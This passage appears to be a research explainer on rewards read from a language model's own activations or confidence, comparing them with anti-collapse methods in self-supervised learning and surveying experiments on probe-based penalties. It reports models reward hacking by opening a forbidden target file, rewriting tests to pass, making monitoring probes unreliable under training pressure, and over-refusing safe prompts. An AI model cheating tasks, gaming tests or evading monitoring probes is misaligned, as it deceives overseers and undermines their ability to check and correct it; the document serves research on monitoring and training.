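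A reward read from the network being trained can also become useless through the policy term. Zhang and colleagues describe how a model rewarded for its own certainty may start producing repetitive strings, and how a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer may settle on a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Even if no gradient flows through the vote, rewarding agreement with the majority favours the wrong answer, and the average reward rises from 0.45 to 1 as the model learns to give that answer every time.

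### Which safeguards have counterparts?

Each safeguard against representation collapse has a rough counterpart when a reward is read from the network being trained. Below, "reader" means the network and probe that together produce the score.

| In self-supervised learning | For a self-read reward | What can change the score of a fixed output |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Detached score | Changes to shared weights |
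| EMA target | Slowly updated reader | The same changes, after a delay |
| Fixed random target | Frozen reader | Nothing |
| Predictor | Refitted probe | Changes to shared weights, and each refit |
| Variance term | Term that keeps labelled examples apart | Changes to shared weights, within limits set by the term |

Zhang and colleagues explicitly model their slowly updated reader on BYOL and DINO. The other four correspondences, and the small numerical examples that test them, are inferences from the two-term gradient and from how the self-supervised methods work, not experimental findings.

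### Stop-gradient and detached score

In the two-action example, detaching the score (applying a stop-gradient to it) removes the push towards a common offset. The offset does not affect the action probabilities, so the policy term has no gradient with respect to it.

But "detachment does not freeze the reader", as Fel and colleagues put it. The policy term still changes the network's weights, and the probe reads activations that depend on many of the same weights. Suppose each action has one weight that adds to both its action logit and its score logit. A detached step of size 1 raises A's weight by 0.15 and lowers B's by 0.15. The probability of A rises to 0.57, and the scores move to 0.82 and 0.18 even though no gradient passed through them.

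In that case the drift helps by widening the gap between the scores. If each weight instead adds to the action logit and subtracts from the score logit, choosing A more often brings the scores closer together. The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, then falls back towards 0.5 as both scores approach 0.5. By then the network chooses A 94% of the time, even though the two actions now earn about the same reward. Detached training can therefore lower the reward it is meant to raise, much as successful SimSiam training can raise its loss. The example is contrived, and it would take experiments to find out how shared weights affect a real probe.

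A stop-gradient on part of a reward has the same limitation. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each step of a model's reasoning by how much it increases the log-probability of the answer:

$$v_i = \log p(\text{answer after step } i) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\log p(\text{answer after step } i-1)\big]$$

The stop-gradient is meant to prevent the model from earning reward by changing the earlier probability. It removes the direct gradient through that probability, but later updates can still change the probability through shared weights.

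### Slow and frozen readers

Zhang and colleagues compute agreement-based rewards using a slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label. The model being trained earns a reward when its answer matches that label. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights, as in BYOL's target network, and the decay rate likewise rises during training. The teacher also serves as the reference copy that GRPO already keeps to penalize changes in output probabilities.

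With a slow reader, a sudden change in the model does not immediately change its own reward, but a lasting change eventually does. Suppose the model's score logits shift permanently by 5, and the reader's logits respond linearly to its weights. With a decay rate of 0.99, the reader has absorbed half the shift after 69 steps. Its scores for A and B are then 0.98 and 0.75, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.23. The delay also does not correct existing errors. If the teacher also prefers the wrong answer, its majority vote rewards that answer from the start. In BYOL, a slow target network did not prevent collapse when the predictor was removed.

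A frozen reader is a fixed earlier copy of the network that processes the new model's output, with a fixed probe reading the copy's activations. The score for a given output doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the score term is zero and the same output always gets the same score. Prasad and colleagues calculate their rewards this way during training to make it harder for the model to evade the probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead calls a probe "frozen" when only the probe's weights stay fixed. In its experiments, the probe reads the current model, so the activations can still change.

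The closest self-supervised counterpart to a frozen reader is BYOL's first experiment, in which a frozen random network supplied the targets. In both cases, training cannot change the source of the training signal. But the random network's features were poor, while a frozen reader uses a trained network and a probe fitted to labelled examples, so it can supply a much more useful signal.

The frozen reader's mistakes are also permanent, and the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a third action, C, lacks the desired quality but scores 0.95. The policy term will move probability from A to C, and freezing the reader does not prevent this. BYOL's online network could not cause the same problem because the images came from a fixed dataset, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning chooses the outputs that its reader scores. Prasad and colleagues accept that their protection might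 fail under further optimisation.

A frozen reader may also fail to show what the current model represents. It runs the old network on the model's output, so it cannot detect a change in the new network's activations that leaves the output the same. A score that does not depend on those activations cannot supply a gradient for changing them directly.

### Predictor and refitted probe

SimSiam's predictor and a refitted probe are both small functions that adapt as a larger network changes. After each model update, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* passes 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers through the current model and continues training its harmfulness probes from their previous weights.

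Refitting the probe can correct for changes that would make a fixed probe fail. If every logit rises by 5, refitting can lower the probe's bias by 5 and recover the original scores. Refitting can also adjust for a rotation like the one that made the fixed door probe fail in the previous section.

The predictor learns from targets that the network produces, and its effect on the encoder's gradient helps prevent collapse. The refitted probe learns which side of the boundary means "harmful" from labels that came from outside the network, and the network cannot change those labels.

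Labels protect the probe only on the kinds of answers they cover. The method above reuses the same labelled answers at every refit while the model's own answers change, so the probe could stay accurate on the old answers but misjudge a new kind. In the three-action example, a probe refitted to A and B might not give C a low score. An attached score adds another risk. Each refit finds the concept's current direction, and the next gradient step pushes along it. Repeating this could make the concept harder to read instead of changing the behaviour it describes.

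### Variance term and labelled separation

A variance term for rewards might penalise scores whose standard deviation falls below a chosen value. This would discourage a reward that is high for everything, but it would not preserve the reward's meaning. A stronger version would require the average score of labelled good examples to exceed that of labelled bad ones by a margin $m$:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\bar r_{\text{good}} - \bar r_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

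Here, A is the good example and B is the bad one, the minimum standard deviation is 0.3, and the margin is 0.6.

| Scores of A and B | Variance penalty | Separation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.998 and 0.974 | 0.288 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

Both penalties detect the shifted scores, but only the separation penalty detects the reversal in the last row, where B now receives the higher reward.

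The penalty has to apply to the same quantity as the reward. The difference between the two logits is 2.77 both before and after the shift, so a penalty on that difference would not prevent the shift. Like VICReg's terms, the penalty is traded off against the rest of the objective, and a large enough incentive to inflate the scores could outweigh it. The scores of other outputs can drift even if the labelled examples stay well separated, so the penalty needs examples that resemble what the model currently produces.

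### Where the comparison fails

A matching loss is the same whether two scores are both 0.1 or both 0.9, so collapse is one of its many perfect solutions. An attached reward is larger when the scores are 0.9, so maximising it pushes every score towards the high end.

This push weakens as the scores approach 1 if the reward is a sigmoid, but it never weakens if the reward is a raw logit. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the loss $\max(0, 1+z)$ for each probe, where a positive $z$ indicates the unwanted property. The gradient is zero once $z$ is below −1, so the loss gives no incentive to lower $z$ further, but the model may still reach −1 without changing its behaviour.

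Many different representations are also acceptable in self-supervised learning, because users usually train a new classifier on the finished encoder. It rarely matters to them which direction encodes colour or shape. A concept reward, however, requires the direction it is read from to keep encoding the same concept throughout training. A fixed probe can fail to measure the intended concept even when the network has high variance, full effective rank and excellent linear evaluation results. Evidence that a method avoids representation collapse therefore does not establish that a reward read from the representation remains valid.

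The success of the stop-gradient in BYOL and SimSiam is the hardest part to apply to a reward read from the network being trained, because it depends on how the encoder and predictor change together during training. A detached reward has no prediction and no target, and its policy term follows a different equation. Treating the score as a constant removes the score term from the gradient, but the remaining updates may still make the score uninformative.

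## What have experiments with self-read rewards found?

The most consistent finding is that a probe becomes unreliable when gradient flows through its score during training, and stays mostly reliable when researchers detach the score. Results for frozen readers are more mixed. They did best in one test of language models, about as well as detached scores in two others, and clearly worse in an experiment that rewarded a model for its own confidence.

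### Curiosity rewards in games

Self-read rewards are older than large language models. Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching situations that it cannot yet predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation $x_t$, such as a screen image, into a vector of features. A second network $f$ guesses the next features from the current observation and the agent's action $a_t$, and the squared error is the reward:

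$$r_t = \big\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The agent seeks large errors while $f$ learns to reduce them, so familiar events gradually stop producing reward and the agent moves on. If the encoder also learned to reduce the error, it could do so by giving a constant output, which would make the reward zero everywhere. Burda and colleagues avoided this by training the encoder on a different task or not training it at all.

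An encoder that keeps learning can change the reward for an unchanged event. Suppose $f$ perfectly predicts the features of a familiar event, and the features have unit length. If further training rotates the feature vector by 10 degrees, the squared error becomes $2-2\cos 10° \approx 0.03$, and the agent is rewarded for the event again until $f$ learns to predict the new features. If the features and predictions all double in size, the reward quadruples. Burda and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of the spread of the agent's returns, which corrects for changes in scale but not for rotations.

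"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared a frozen random encoder with one trained by inverse dynamics (identifying the action from two consecutive observations). The agents never saw the game score, which was used only to evaluate them. Agents with learned features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Learned features did better than random features in 55% of the games. Using raw pixels without an encoder worked badly in every environment.

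Learned features had a clearer advantage in new surroundings. Agents practised on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then trained on other levels, with curiosity as their only reward throughout. The practice helped agents with either kind of features on a level with the same daytime colours, but on a night-time level it helped only those with learned features.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of features that change during training, because the random encoder was both fixed and untrained. Freezing a trained encoder would separate these two factors. Burda and colleagues considered this but noted that an agent acting at random would collect training images only from near its starting point.

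Fixed features also don't help when the environment is random. In a maze with a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, agents with either kind of features learned much more slowly. $f$ can't learn to predict the next channel, so switching channels always gives the agent a reward.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and two colleagues introduced later in 2018, makes the prediction task less dependent on chance. One network is trained to match a frozen random network's output for the current observation, and its error is the reward. The trained network does not have to predict the next observation, and its target for any given observation never changes. BYOL's first experiment used the same arrangement to learn features.

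BYOL-Explore, which Zhaohan Daniel Guo and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses features that change during training. It predicts a target network's representations of future observations, and the prediction error is both the encoder's loss and the agent's reward. Training the encoder therefore reduces the agent's reward, and if the encoder collapsed, the agent would have no reward left to seek. BYOL's stop-gradient and slow target network guard against collapse. The slow target also limits how quickly the reward for a familiar event can change.

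### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded language models for confidence in their own answers. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty. At each position $i$ in an answer of length $n$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Self-certainty is the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ and these probabilities $p_i$:

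$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)$$

If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The score has no upper limit. Intuitor samples several answers to each problem, compares their scores using GRPO, and makes the more confident answers more likely. The score is detached, meaning that no gradient flows through it.

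Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared self-certainty as a reward with two other rewards, one for correct answers and one for agreeing with the model's own most common answer. The first two test sets contain mathematics problems, and the third contains programming tasks.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
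| None (before training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Both self-read rewards improved mathematics accuracy nearly as much as training on correct answers did. After ten updates, Intuitor had already reached 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final results. Training made the model more confident overall, which raised its reward, but the reward remained informative because the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. It did so better than the confidence of the model trained on correct answers.

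In most runs, Zhao and colleagues scored answers with the current version of the model. They also tried scoring with a frozen copy of the starting model, using smaller batches of 224 answers. Around the 100th update, the model trained on frozen scores began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the current model remained stable.

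The frozen copy kept giving the extra text a high score, so training kept rewarding the model for producing it. It is less clear why the moving reader avoided the problem, and a moving reader does not always avoid it. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original settings to the 7-billion-parameter model, it solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one. It did this even before the first update, and training made it worse. They stabilised training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling sixteen answers per problem.

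Training also failed when Zhao and colleagues used an attached version of the confidence reward, with self-certainty directly as the loss so that gradient flowed through it. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. This matches the difference between the two gradient terms in the previous section, since a direct loss can raise an answer's score without making the model choose better answers.

Even with the score detached, training can fail under some measures of confidence. Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO to reward low entropy, meaning next-token probabilities concentrated on few tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B already gave many repetitive answers, and after a few updates it produced the same character for every prompt. This is close to complete collapse, but in the model's outputs instead of its representations. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy as with self-certainty, then declined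 steadily over two passes through the problems while its answers grew longer.

Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer produced shorter and shorter answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Dividing by length made answers longer, and training became unstable. A confidence reward can thus fail because its score depends on answer length, even if its gradient is detached.

The majority-vote run showed no such decline, but it went through the training problems only once, in about 59 updates. Agreement may be a less reliable guide to correctness over longer training. Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues reported in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that agreement initially correlated with correctness, but that rewarding it could eventually favour confidently wrong answers.

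### Detached, attached and frozen scores on the same task

Unlike the confidence experiments, a study by Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used a probe for a particular concept. It compared detached, attached and frozen probe scores on a task where a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, could cheat. In the task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. The exact target is in a separate file, which the instructions forbid the model to open.

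The task reward is $0.8+0.2/n$ for a solution on the $n$th attempt, and zero without a solution. Opening the forbidden file lets the model solve the problem sooner, so the task reward favours cheating. To counter this, the researchers trained a probe on layer 19 to distinguish forbidden file access from permitted actions. They scored each run by the probe's highest reading, standardised the scores within groups of 32 runs, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the standardised score from the task reward.

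Suppose the model opens the file and solves the problem on its first attempt, earning 1. If its score is one standard deviation above the group's average, the penalty reduces its reward to 0.6. A run that takes four honest attempts earns 0.85, and a score one standard deviation below the average raises that to 1.25, so the honest run now earns more. Because the scores are standardised within the group, raising them all by the same amount doesn't change the penalties.

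Without a penalty, the share of runs that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction did not help. Deleting the cheating runs before each update worked in only one of three trials. All the versions with a meaningful internal score nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and by the end of the 150 updates, the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file.

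"Honest" here means only that the model avoided the forbidden action. The target was always the lowest number in the stated interval, so the model could learn that pattern and answer immediately without opening the file. The results show that the penalty stopped the forbidden action, but not that the model learned to search for the target as intended.

A chess test that none of the models had trained on gives better evidence about how well the training generalized. It used 512 puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move.

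| Training on Countdown | Opens the chess file | Solves honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the current model | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Better features could explain the frozen reader's lead on chess just as well as stable features could. Fel and colleagues describe the frozen model as Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the 9-billion-parameter model they trained and has its own concept direction. A fair test of freezing would use a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model.

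### What the probes could still read on Countdown

All three kinds of score stopped the cheating, but they affected the probe differently. Fel and colleagues passed a fixed set of runs from the original model through each trained model and measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5.

The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with the attached score and stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other scores. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the information about file access was still present and easy to read, even though the original probe no longer measured it reliably in the attached runs.

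The other runs also showed a loss, though a smaller one. The trained model's activations changed even when the score came from a frozen model, so researchers who want to inspect the trained model still have to check whether their old probe works on it.

### When the internal score is the main reward

On Countdown, the model still received a task reward for solving problems. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues used an internal measure of harmfulness as the whole reward, with a separate penalty to keep the model close to a teacher model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

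The attached method was the hinge loss from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, with a probe refitted after every update. The other two methods took their scores from the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. One recalculated this direction from the current model after every update, and the other used a frozen copy of the starting model. Neither let gradients flow through the score.

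Fel and colleagues selected the least harmful checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness and answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts. The table gives results on prompts they didn't use for the selection. The last column is the original probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one (0.5 is chance).

| Model and reward | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe |
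|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, detached | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, detached | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama, frozen | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The detached and frozen scores reduced harmfulness more than the attached probe did and kept the original probe nearly intact, but they also made both models refuse more safe requests. Freezing the score instead of only detaching it made little difference to harmfulness or to the probe. On safe prompts, the frozen score did somewhat worse than the detached one on Mistral and better on Llama. Each setting had only one run, so these small differences could be due to chance.

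The attached method also used a different kind of concept direction, which could have affected the probe. To check this, the researchers used the original kind of probe as a detached reward, and its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also took a method that scored the model's outputs with a frozen reader and added an attached loss from the original probe. With the added loss, the AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. Given both results, the gradient through the score is the most likely cause of the damage.

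Refitting the probe during attached training improved the training signal but did not keep the original probe accurate. After 50 updates, attached training had lowered the original probe's AUROC to 0.58–0.64, with or without refitting. With a fixed probe, harmfulness on a standard set of prompts stalled at 0.53–0.62. With a refitted probe, it fell to 0.05–0.07, but by then the models answered only 36–52% of safe prompts. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.84–0.86, nearly as well as before training.

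After 400 attached updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, below chance, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, so harmfulness was still almost entirely linearly readable.

Training with the frozen reader eventually failed in another way. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe's AUROC was still about 0.85, and measured harmfulness was only 0.01. But the models answered harmful requests with long moral lectures or repeated refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. As in the Intuitor experiment, freezing the reader did not stop the models from producing text that scored well but wasn't useful.

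### A concept can move while its probe still works

The harmfulness direction moved under every method, including those that kept the original probe working. Fel and colleagues measured the angle between the difference in average activation at the start of training and the same difference at the end. On Mistral, the angle reached 62 degrees with the attached probe and about 50 degrees with the frozen reader, although the original probe still worked well with the frozen reader.

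A probe can keep working after a concept's direction has rotated. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and harmful and safe answers initially differ by (1, 0). If training changes the difference to (1, 1.19), its direction has rotated by 50 degrees, but the difference in the first coordinate is still 1. The probe fails only if the difference it reads shrinks, changes sign or becomes small compared with other variation. Rotation is therefore a reason to test the probe again, but it doesn't prove that the probe has failed.

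### A linear model of concept drift

Fel and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain why a concept can become unreadable in one direction and readable in another. The input $x$ includes wanted features and one unwanted feature, $u$. The first layer $W$ encodes the input, a fixed projection $P$ removes the directions that initially encode $u$, and the second layer $w$ makes a prediction, $\hat y = w^\top PWx$. The projection represents the limit of a very strong penalty on activations.

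Let $W_u$ be the part of the first layer that encodes $u$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. During further training,

$$\dot W_u = -\,Pw\;\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

The vector $Pw$ has no component in the removed directions, so the old encoding does not change. A new encoding grows along $Pw$, which the second layer already uses to read the wanted features. The right-hand side does not depend on $W_u$, so growth can start immediately even if the projection removed $u$ entirely.

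The new encoding's growth rate depends on how useful the feature is for the task. Suppose the features are independent and have unit variance, and the loss is half the squared error. If the model was well trained before the projection, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]=-\beta$ immediately afterwards, where $\beta$ is the weight of $u$ in the best linear predictor. With $\beta=0.5$, the new encoding initially grows by half the length of $Pw$ per unit of training time. With $\beta=0$, the feature doesn't help with the task, so training has no tendency to restore it.

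A refitted linear probe can find this new encoding. Fel and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they discouraged OLMo 3 7B, another language model, from relying on a sycophancy direction during preference training. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while the AUROC of a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

Refitted linear probes may sometimes miss a feature that a network still encodes. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly recalculated which directions to remove. With at least 20 training steps between recalculations, a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the variance in the unwanted feature. With ten steps or fewer, it explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe still explained 99%. They ran this experiment only once, and the language models showed little sign of the same shift to nonlinear encoding.

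The linear model describes strong direct pressure on activations while the task still rewards using the concept. It does not include a detached reward or a model that chooses its own outputs, so it cannot predict how much drift those would cause.

### Feature rewards from a frozen model

Prasad and colleagues tested a frozen reader on a larger task. Their model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, reviewed claims that a monitoring probe had flagged as probably false, and could keep, retract or correct each one. Separate probes, reading the frozen starting model's activations, scored the retractions and corrections. A language model judge also scored whether each response was legible and on topic. The study did not compare the frozen reader with a moving one during training.

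The probes had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments and cost about 90 times less to run per scored response. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but this overstates the effect of training on the model's own habits. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while the model was writing it, which improved what followed.
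- 13 points came from fixing the flagged claims themselves.

With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The full result also depended on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to select the best. The probes were trained on the starting model's activations, but for this selection they could read the trained model's. They still helped, which is indirect evidence that training the model had left them usable.

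### Concept directions under ordinary reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not necessarily move concept directions much. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, rewarding them for passing tests and not for an internal score. In some runs the models could rewrite the tests, and they learned to cheat that way.

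The researchers measured activation directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed mainly in that concept, and used the average difference in activations across 60 of the pairs as the direction. They did this for the starting model, a model trained without access to the tests, and one trained with access. For all three concepts, the trained models' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the starting model's, meaning they had rotated by at most about 8 degrees.

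The shortcut direction also continued to distinguish cheating runs from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.97. Unrelated directions, such as formality and verbosity, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The average shortcut score rose as the model cheated more often, although the direction itself barely changed.

The directions appeared less stable in the Countdown experiment, where refitted probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the originals after attached training, and 0.65 to 0.75 in the other runs. The figures are not directly comparable, because Wu and Tang averaged differences between everyday sentences unrelated to their programming task, while Fel and colleagues refitted probes on runs of Countdown itself. Several different probe directions can also separate the same examples almost equally well, so a refitted probe may change direction even when the activations barely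 move. Measuring both kinds of direction in the same training runs, with and without a self-read reward, would show how much of the movement the reward causes.
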